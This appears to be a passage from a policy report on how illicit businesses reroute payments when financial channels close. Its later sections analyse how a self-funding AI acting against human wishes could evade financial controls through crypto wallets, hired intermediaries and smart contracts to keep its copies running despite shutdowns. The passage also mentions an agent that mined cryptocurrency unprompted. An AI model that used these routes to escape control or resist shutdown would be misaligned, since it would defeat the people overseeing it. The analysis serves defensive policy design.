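Computer scientists studied more directly how hard a channel is to replace by buying goods from illegal online sellers, tracing the payments, and watching what happened when someone cut the sellers off. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, began with nearly a billion links from junk email sent between August and October 2010. The links advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Most of the shops belonged to affiliate programmes, which handle payment and delivery and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

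A card payment passes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the seller's bank. Levchenko and colleagues made more than 100 purchases of spam-advertised goods and identified the seller's bank for 76 of them. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. Because this figure measures spam rather than sales, a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would still count heavily. The figure also depends on each programme using the same bank for all its shops, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

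Concentration alone doesn't make a service hard to replace. A single company had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised web addresses, but spammers could easily switch companies and buy new addresses for less than a dollar. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange and cost more to set up, and few of the world's thousands of banks were willing to accept a risky seller.

Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programmes still used the same bank, and those that switched nearly always moved to a bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. Sellers could replace one bank, but the small number of alternatives suggested that pressure on all of them might work.

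### When brands complained to Visa

Companies soon began to apply that pressure. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a website and report the sale to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmaceutical and 15 software programmes for about two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes.

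Almost every account that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then checked whether their next purchases from the same programme succeeded and which bank took the money:

| Next purchases from the programme | After accounts without a complaint (185) | After accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
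| None succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks, but they made little difference to whether the programmes could still take payments. Purchases stopped succeeding in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without one. After a complaint, failure was less common among pharmaceutical programmes (13% compared with 18%) and more common among software programmes (38% compared with 18%), although the 38% is only six accounts out of 16. Some purchases may also have failed because sellers refused to serve suspected investigators. The percentages are based on numbers of accounts, not amounts of money, so they can't give a displacement rate.

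McCoy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the campaign devastated the trade in counterfeit software. Their best evidence is what the sellers told their partners. One programme announced in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian-language forum later reported that all the software programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, because two had kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, which left the company no grounds for another complaint. Still, the announcements and the failed purchases are together convincing evidence that much of the trade stopped, at least for a time.

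The software campaign probably worked better than the pharmaceutical one because a major manufacturer pursued every programme and every new account. A bank that took on one of these software sellers could expect another complaint almost immediately. Pharmaceutical companies were less thorough, and they faced larger and more profitable sellers. In the economic model's terms, the software company tightened the backup channels as well as the main one.

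### What switching banks costs a seller

Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. If the account closes, the seller may forfeit this money even if it finds another bank. A programme with sales of $1 million a month could lose between $300,000 and $600,000, whereas the brand owner's test purchase costs a few tens of dollars.

Risky sellers also pay more for each transaction. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay its card processor less than 2% of sales, while a risky online seller might pay 10% or more. Savage, who worked on both spam studies, put profit at about 16% of revenue (slides, 2013). If the cost of taking payments rose from 10% to 20% of revenue and nothing else changed, profit would fall from about 16% to 6%. A fee that could ruin a counterfeit pill seller would hardly affect a cocaine trafficker, whose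 margin is much larger.

Some of the defences sellers adopted reduced their sales. Several pharmaceutical programmes began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers misdescribed their business to the card networks. In 2010, close to 90% of the traced pharmaceutical payments carried the correct description, but by mid-2012 about 70% of recent ones were misdescribed. Visa can fine banks heavily for this, so these accounts were less secure than the ones they replaced.

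The blockade became less effective over time. In a 2016 talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described specialist firms that kept card payments open for counterfeit sellers and had become essential to the sellers' profits. Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments* reports that the problem of fraudulent merchants has changed and worsened in recent years, and that some small processors tolerated dubious sellers in return for much higher fees. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* reports that Mastercard and Visa went on serving dubious merchants who had found new bank accounts. Visa still accepts complaints from brand owners, according to its *Report Brand Abuse* page. Closing accounts eventually created a market for firms that could replace them, though at a higher price.

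### PayPal and the attack-for-hire sites

Researchers next tried a blockade on booters, websites that knock other sites or online gamers offline for a fee. Customers usually pay by monthly subscription, often with PayPal. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) monitored 23 of these sites from April 2014. After about six weeks they began reporting the sites' accounts to PayPal, which investigated, froze them and looked for others.

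Before the reports, between 70% and 80% of the booters could take PayPal payments on a typical day. The share dropped to about 50% within a day or two, reached a low of around 10%, and then fluctuated between 10% and 30%. The average PayPal account lasted almost eight days before the intervention and about three afterwards. Seven of the 23 booters shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

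The study had no comparison group, and Karami and colleagues had chosen sites that could use PayPal at least half the time during the first six weeks. Some of those sites would have lost PayPal later without any intervention, but gradual losses would not explain such a sudden drop in the same week the reports began. The study ended in July 2014, too early to tell whether the booters would recover.

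The booters earned too little to open accounts with a bank, as the pill sellers did. Karami and colleagues estimate that a dedicated card-processing account required $25,000 to $50,000 in advance. Pill sellers with revenues of millions of dollars a month could afford this, but one established booter, Asylum Stresser, took in only about $35,000 in 18 months.

Leaked and published records suggest that Bitcoin was a poor replacement for PayPal because fewer customers would pay with it. At Asylum Stresser, which took PayPal, 15% of registered users bought a subscription. At another site that took both PayPal and Bitcoin, 23% did. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% did. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many people may have registered out of curiosity, and its records cover only its first two weeks. But 42 of its 225 support requests were from people who wanted to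 pay with PayPal, so the payment method explains at least part of the low subscription rate.

### How much of vDOS's income moved to Bitcoin

*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analyses two years of leaked records from vDOS, one of the most successful booters, covering $597,000 in revenue and 915,000 attacks. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports the paper's main results. vDOS's PayPal income had averaged $28,523 a month over five months. In August 2015, after PayPal began closing vDOS's accounts, PayPal income fell by $12,458 while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, a displacement rate of 51% (6,360/12,458).

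In September vDOS took $18,167 through other card processors, so displacement may briefly have been almost complete. But those firms closed the accounts as they learned what vDOS was selling. This income had fallen to $1,700 by June 2016, and by July Bitcoin was the only payment channel left. Total revenue in the last full month was just over $20,000, down from a peak of more than $42,000.

The August figures imply that Bitcoin had brought in about $9,000 a month before the intervention. If PayPal income had fallen to zero by the end, it had dropped by $28,500 while other payments had risen by about $11,000, which gives a longer-term displacement rate of roughly 39%. Revenue had been growing before the intervention, so vDOS may have lost even more compared with what it would otherwise have earned.

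These figures count what customers paid, which may be more than the owners kept. A reader who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article claimed that PayPal had been closing booters' accounts for years and that less than half of the money generally reached the owners, so switching to Bitcoin had increased their income. The objection is reasonable, because PayPal does freeze the balance when it restricts an account. But if the owners had kept exactly half of their PayPal income, their total income, including Bitcoin, would still have fallen from about $23,000 a month before the intervention to $20,000 at the end, though by much less than customer payments fell.

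The number of attacks also fell, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. This is rare evidence that closing a payment channel reduced the crime itself. Some customers may have moved to another booter, which the vDOS records would not show. But PayPal was closing other booters' accounts too, so those customers would often have had the same trouble paying.

### Why customers' habits matter

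Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal or similar methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The site's owners needed to learn to accept Bitcoin only once, but each customer had to open an account with an exchange, buy coins and send them. Someone who wanted to spend $20 on disrupting a rival's video game could easily decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

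Pill and software sellers also depended on card payments. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks. Some programmes tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin after they lost their card accounts, but McCoy and colleagues report that the software sellers' attempts failed. A buyer who can't pay by card at one website can also go to a competitor that still accepts cards.

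In the blockade studies, thousands of casual customers had to change how they paid. Huione's users, by contrast, were professionals who already held stablecoins and depended on the service for their living, so most of their trade soon moved to Tudou. Displacement rates in one setting are therefore a poor predictor of rates in the other.

Payment habits can change, however. Vu (2025), in a presentation on booters, describes customers as often paying in cryptocurrency. Far fewer people had ever bought cryptocurrency by 2016, when the vDOS records end, so a booter would probably lose fewer customers to the same blockade today. Some crimes, such as ransomware, never depended on these habits. Victims told to pay in Bitcoin will find out how because they need their files back.

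Like Sweden's identification procedures for cheques, the blockades also stopped criminals from earning some of the money. Displacement is likely to be higher for a trafficker who already has the cash, because he only has to persuade a launderer.

### Conversion points

Card networks and PayPal are also conversion points, because they turn customers' money into money an illegal business can use. A single conversion point may serve several channels. For example, if exchanges check their customers more strictly, cryptocurrency becomes less useful to fraudsters, drug brokers and booters alike, even if they store or move it in different ways.

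The effect of closing exchanges depends on how much of a group's spending has to be in ordinary money. Suppose a group earns 100 units in stablecoins and owes 100 units in bills, 80 of which it can pay in stablecoins. Closing every exchange would affect only the remaining 20. If the group had to pay all its workers and suppliers in ordinary money, the closure would affect all 100. As more suppliers accept cryptocurrency, closing exchanges disrupts the groups that use it less.

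Conversion points are also easier to regulate than the transfers between them. Two people can exchange cryptocurrency without a company, but converting a large amount into ordinary money usually requires a business that holds enough of it, such as an exchange. Hawala and cash brokers can also do this, so closing exchanges would send some of the business to them. Whether the closures reduced illicit finance would depend on how much those brokers could handle and what they charged.

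### Stablecoin freezes

When a stablecoin issuer freezes a wallet, it blocks only the money in it that day. US authorities took $52.8 million from Xinbi's network with Tether's help. This was a large loss for the owners, but only about 0.2% of the money that had passed through the marketplace by Elliptic's count.

Freezes should discourage criminals from saving in stablecoins more than from making payments with them. Suppose an issuer freezes 1% of illicit holdings each month. Someone who holds the coins for a week would expect to lose about 0.25%, which is small compared with an 8% laundering fee, while someone who holds them for a year would expect to lose about 11%. Faster freezing would make payments more expensive too, but the issuer would have to identify the wallets faster.

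Some users have responded by moving away from Tether, as the Garantex network did and Xinbi's managers said they would. But a less common coin has fewer buyers, so its holders may have to accept a worse price or rely more on a few exchanges. If criminals started paying noticeably more to convert these coins than Tether's, that would be good evidence that freezing had made Tether's stablecoin hard to replace. An announced switch is much weaker evidence because users may not follow. Few of Huione's users followed it to ChatMe.

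### How the channels compare

Asterisks in the table below mark entries based on transaction records, account books or systematic test purchases. The other entries are judgements based on case reports and on how the channel works. The table omits Nazzari and Favarin's median of 8% because it covers professional launderers in general rather than a single channel. Estimates of capacity are especially weak. For example, VICE quotes a claim, not a measurement, that international cash-exchange networks can move "billions in currency".

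| Channel | Cost | Capacity | Speed | People or presence needed | Exposure to freezing | Need for a conversion point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | Varies widely | Very large | Hours to days | Account holders, often companies | High | High if the money starts as cash |
| Smuggled cash | 10–17%* | €200,000–400,000 per courier* | Days | Many couriers* | Low, but open to seizure | High for large purchases |
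| Hawala and Chinese brokers | Often low | Large in some cases | Often the same day | A broker at each end | Low, except for brokers' bank accounts | Brokers do the conversion |
| False invoices | Unknown | Large | Usually weeks | Trading firms, usually with real goods | Moderate, through the bank payment | Low if the money is already in a bank |
| Front companies | Taxes and running costs | Limited by believable sales | Months | Premises and staff | High once the takings are in a bank | The business does the conversion |
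| Property | Taxes, legal fees and resale costs | Large per purchase | Weeks to months | A buyer and usually a lawyer | High, because it cannot move | High when the owner sells |
| Stablecoins | Low to send, more to convert | $35 million a day at one marketplace* | Minutes | Few until conversion | High if the issuer cooperates | High for ordinary spending |
| Card and PayPal payments | 10% or more for risky sellers using cards | Large | Days, with some money held for months | A willing bank or payment company* | High* | They are conversion points |

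## Whether an AI could reroute around financial controls

All the evidence on displacement so far is about people. AI safety researchers have begun to consider AI systems that act against human wishes and need money for computing, online services or human help. If the authorities tried to cut off such a system's money, it might change channels as criminals do. No case of this has been well documented yet, so a forecast has to draw on published threat models, early records of AI agents making payments, and what researchers know about criminals.

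### The scenario

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a threat model called autonomous replication, citing METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In this scenario, an AI system earns money, acquires computing power, installs copies of itself on it, and adapts when something blocks it.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent could fund itself. Today a human sponsor usually pays for an agent's computing and can stop the agent by withdrawing access. An agent becomes self-funding once its expected income covers the cost of running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and redoing failed work. Whoever operates the server can still switch the agent off, so it becomes hard to stop only if it can start new copies faster than other people shut down the old ones.

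In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, citing a benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have become far more capable since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

An AI might also misuse money that people have entrusted to it. Ant International, a payments company, now offers a business account that agents can use within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). An agent with access to such an account doesn't need to pass an identity check, because its employer already has. Among human crimes, this is closest to embezzlement, and the obvious control is a spending limit set by the employer.

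### What agents pay for today

AI agents already hold wallets and spend money, mostly with their owners' permission. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe some cases that went wrong. One agent tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another to hand over $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Only the Alibaba case resembles an AI rerouting money around financial controls, and it involved earning money rather than getting past a control.

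The sums that agents pay each other and online services are still tiny. The most widely used system is x402, a protocol that lets websites charge software small amounts in stablecoins. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain over 280 days to June 2026. They averaged about 32 cents and totalled $44.1 million, as much as the guarantee marketplace Xinbi handled in a day and a quarter.

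About 85% of the x402 payments stayed within a single wallet or a group of linked wallets, so they don't show that anyone outside wanted to trade. Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of independent demand to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at about $15.0 million, which is within that range. A large purchase of computing would stand out among 32-cent payments, but an AI could instead make an ordinary stablecoin transfer, which would be harder to notice because there are many more of them.

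### What each channel demands

An AI can't carry banknotes, so it would need people to collect, store and deliver them, as the Dutch cocaine smugglers did. Any of those people could keep the money. An AI would also struggle to become a hawala broker, because brokers have to trust each other, often through family or long acquaintance. It could, however, be the hidden customer behind someone who hands cash to a broker.

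Banks and card companies ask customers for a name, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, notes that anti-money-laundering rules assume a human account holder. An AI acting alone would therefore have to use somebody else's identity, with or without that person's knowledge. A front company needs a registered owner and usually staff, though an online business could do without premises. A property purchase needs a legal buyer, and trade-based laundering needs firms that can ship goods or at least invoice for them.

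In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed passing identity checks among the few parts of autonomous replication that were still difficult for AI models. This may have become easier as models improved. A check's effectiveness also depends on whether it requires something software can't supply, such as an in-person visit.

An AI could hold cryptocurrency without a body or a name, because whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money. Marino and Juels argue that this makes cryptocurrency unusually suitable for an AI, and that the main remaining controls are the points where it is converted to ordinary money and the powers of stablecoin issuers. A trafficker eventually converts his cryptocurrency because he wants to buy things like a house and groceries. An AI mainly needs things that companies sell online, and Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of cloud computing and AI model access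 already accept cryptocurrency. An AI might therefore never need ordinary money, except perhaps to pay people.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against overestimating what a wallet does for an AI. A wallet lets software pay without a human approving each transaction, but it doesn't protect the software from the people who run its servers.

### Why an AI might reroute more easily

An AI could search for a new channel much faster than a human launderer, and many copies could search at once. Criminals usually need time to learn a new method, and an AI might shorten that time considerably.

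But many of the groups that researchers have studied were held back by what other people were willing to do, rather than by the need to learn. Few of Huione's sellers followed it to another messaging app, and most PayPal customers of the attack-for-hire site vDOS wouldn't switch to Bitcoin. An AI that needs customers or partners would face the same constraint.

Making many attempts at once also carries a risk, because copies of one system are likely to behave alike, and a bank that learns to recognise one may recognise the others. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, lists correlated behaviour among agents as a danger to payment systems, but here it would help investigators. Ling and colleagues linked many wallets through shared funding, though they point out that a lawful company funding its customers' agents leaves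 the same pattern.

In the economic model, criminals switch channels because the authorities confiscate part of their money. Prison plays no role, so the model could also apply to software, which the threat of prison can't deter. An AI that needs money to keep running would lose as much from a seizure as a trafficker would.

The comparison with criminals is weaker when it comes to giving up. A fraudster can take a lawful job when fraud stops paying, and a tax evader can declare the account and pay a penalty. An AI operating without permission has no similar way out unless somebody offers one. Controls might therefore limit what it can buy without persuading it to stop, and so deter it less than they deter humans.

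An AI might also earn its money lawfully, for example from freelance programming, and have only its identity to disguise. Much of banks' monitoring is designed to detect the proceeds of crime and would miss such an AI. Terrorist financing is a closer comparison than drug trafficking, because it can also begin with small, lawful sums. But anti-money-laundering rules would produce less intelligence on an AI than they do on terrorists if the AI's payments never passed through a firm that files reports.

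An AI with no use for luxuries might accept fees that would put off a trafficker. But it may not differ much from criminals in this respect, since the Dutch smugglers paid as much as 17%, and the fees would still leave the AI with less to spend on computing.

An AI could also pay people to do what it can't. Qu and colleagues point to a website where AI agents already hire humans for physical tasks. Marino and Juels write that a smart contract can pay a worker automatically once a program confirms that the work is done, so the worker doesn't have to trust the employer or even know that it is an AI. The Dutch smugglers' success in recruiting couriers suggests that an AI could find helpers too. But a smart contract can check only what software can verify, so it gives good protection to a worker who is owed money but much less to an employer who has handed over cash for delivery.

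### Why it might find rerouting harder

A person who holds an AI's money can keep it, and the AI can't go to court to get it back. Criminals can't either, but they can rely on relatives, reputations and the threat of violence. An AI could build a reputation under a false name, as sellers on guarantee marketplaces do, but it has no family to vouch for it.

An AI's human helpers could also report it. Undercover agents caught a launderer who worked for the Jalisco cartel, and police could approach an AI in the same way. A helper who thought he had an ordinary employer might feel little loyalty after learning the truth, and a reward could make him more likely to report it. Nobody knows how people would react, and many might never find out whom they were working for.

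Public ledgers would let investigators follow an AI's money once they had found one of its wallets. The first wallet would be hard to find, because the ledger doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it. Investigators often identify human criminals when the criminals convert coins at an exchange that has their names on record, but an AI that spends its coins directly may never use an exchange. However, its purchases would leave other records. A company that rents out computing, for example, has records of which machines it supplied and when they ran.

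Stablecoin freezes would threaten an AI saving for a large purchase more than one paying for its computing by the hour. Either could avoid this risk by using a coin that nobody can freeze, if enough sellers accepted it.

Of the things an AI might buy, large-scale computing is probably the hardest to replace. The biggest models need many specialised chips working together, and a handful of companies own most of the data centres that house those chips. The spam trade also once depended on a few banks, but most programmes that lost an account after a complaint found another bank.

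Small sellers of computing might likewise take on an AI that the large companies refused. But they can't supply more computing than their chips allow, whereas a small bank can process much the same card payment as a large one. Many resellers also rent from the large companies, which could require them to check their own customers. These limits offer less protection if a dangerous AI can run on modest hardware or steals computing instead of buying it.

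### When tightening a channel would deny resources

As in the two-channel model, a control's effect depends on the cost and capacity of the next-best channel. For an AI that pays its own running costs, the effect also depends on how far its income exceeds them.

Suppose an AI earns 100 units a month in stablecoins and needs 60 units' worth of computing to keep running. It buys from sellers who accept coins directly and gets 97 units' worth for its 100. These sellers then start refusing customers they can't identify, so the AI has to buy through people who keep a share:

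| How it buys computing | Computing received | Left after running costs | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before the control | 97 | 37 | – |
| Middlemen keep 10%, no limit | 90 | 30 | 100% |
| Middlemen keep 30%, no limit | 70 | 10 | 100% |
| Middlemen keep 50%, no limit | 50 | −10 | 100% |
| Middlemen keep 30%, handle at most 50 units | 35 | −25 | 50% |

In three of these cases, all the money moves to the replacement channel, but the results differ greatly. With a 10% fee, the control mostly reroutes the money, while a 30% fee leaves the AI able to survive but with almost three-quarters less to spend on growth.

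With a 50% fee, the control delays the outcome. The AI must pay 120 units a month for 60 units of computing, so it draws 20 units a month from its savings. Savings of 120 units would last six months. In that time, investigators could find the AI, but it could also find a cheaper channel.

The last case comes closest to denial, because savings don't help when the middlemen can't handle more money. Even then, the AI might keep going by running fewer copies or a smaller model, which would cut its costs in a way that a gang with fixed debts to suppliers can't. Financial controls may therefore be better at limiting an AI's scale than at shutting it down.

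That can still matter a great deal if other people are removing the AI's copies. Suppose starting a new copy costs 4 units. The AI can add about nine copies a month with 37 units left over, but only two or three with the 10 units left after a 30% fee. If companies and police shut down five a month, the number of copies falls under the 30% fee. It still grows under a 10% fee, because the AI can add seven a month.

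Small profit margins would make an AI more vulnerable to fees. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and another system's advertised running cost of roughly a dollar an hour. At that rate, a week of continuous running would cost $168. An agent with both that income and that cost would have $166 left after a 17% fee, $2 less than it needs to keep running. The two figures come from different systems and neither is a careful measurement, but they suggest that a fee a cocaine trafficker can easily afford might stop an agent with ordinary online earnings. An AI that made large sums from fraud or trading could absorb the fee much more easily.

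### All channels or the point of spending

Governments could try to tighten every channel at once. Peri's case for enforcement across financial and non-financial channels would also apply to an AI, because an AI would look for the cheapest channel left. But enforcement remains weak in many countries, and an AI that isn't tied to one place could use whichever country was laxest. Tighter controls everywhere would also lead to more de-risking.

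Controls could instead apply where the money is spent. Providers could verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power, however the customer pays. Switching from stablecoins to cash or hawala would not help an AI avoid this check. It would have to find a laxer seller or buy under someone else's name.

Evidence from property somewhat supports this approach. Purchases of British property from tax havens fell after the government announced its ownership register, whereas the American reporting orders, under which nobody checked the names, seem to have had no lasting effect. Requiring computing sellers to identify their customers would probably fail in the same way if the sellers accepted whatever name a customer gave.

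Control at the point of spending would do less to stop an AI from hiring people, since almost anyone can sell their labour. Qu and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases and asking for human verification in sensitive settings. They think centralised control would make self-funding agents rarer but would not prevent them altogether. That would still be worthwhile, although they warn that even a few such agents could have a large effect.

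Lawful customers would bear most of the inconvenience. Identity checks on people buying computing power would delay researchers and start-ups, and could exclude people in countries where official documents are hard to get. Checking only large customers would spare most lawful users but leave smaller purchases unchecked.

Sellers would wrongly block more legitimate buyers if they screened every purchase an agent makes. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent within 40 days, and that shopping was its most common use. A screening system that wrongly blocked 1% of them would affect 100,000 people.

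Some companies already block agents more broadly. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are turning away agents that can pay. This resembles de-risking by banks and could backfire in a similar way. If lawful users responded by disguising their agents as people, a rogue AI would have more disguised agents to hide among.

### Current rules on identifying agents in payments

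Davidovic and Tourpe explain that payment law in most countries requires a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the person or company that holds the account, or from a legally recognised agent. This requirement is harder to meet when the owner of an AI agent gives it a general instruction, such as to buy a book at the best price once it comes out, and never approves the particular payment. One solution is a digitally signed mandate that records who authorised the agent and how much it may spend. Fixed rules then check each payment against the mandate, so the AI's judgement doesn't decide whether the payment goes through.

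The industry calls its wider effort "know your agent", after the rule that banks must know their customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms establish which legal person an agent acts for, what that person has authorised it to do, and who can revoke its authority. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September 2026 on a shared way to recognise trusted agents, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Visa and a JPMorgan payments unit are among the companies now running pilots, according to *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026).

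Singapore's SAFR framework is one of the more detailed official proposals. Before each action by an AI agent, a bank would confirm the agent's identity and permissions, and a program would check the action against the applicable rules. The action would then go ahead, go ahead but be flagged for later review, wait for human approval, or be blocked. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank developed SAFR with eight financial companies and is separately finalising broader guidelines on AI risk, which will cover agents. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

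The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has "strongly" encouraged firms' boards to consider safeguards on AI, including agents, according to GMA Network's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. This recommendation is not binding.

These schemes work best when owners want their agents to be recognised. An AI acting against human wishes would have no reason to register. The schemes would constrain it only if banks and sellers refused unregistered agents and could tell them apart from human customers.

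American lawmakers discussed in September who should be responsible for payments made by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Meanwhile, FinCEN has dropped several plans that would have tightened oversight of cryptocurrency. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that in October FinCEN abandoned a rule on mixers and a 2020 proposal on self-hosted wallets. FinCEN also withdrew a plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

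In June, US regulators proposed a rule that would require stablecoin issuers to identify their customers. It would cover only people who deal directly with an issuer, because the regulators judged it unfeasible to check everyone who holds a coin (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). By August the debate had moved to exchanges and wallet providers, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). An AI that received stablecoins from a customer and paid a computing provider with them would never deal with the issuer, so the proposed rule wouldn't require anyone to identify it.
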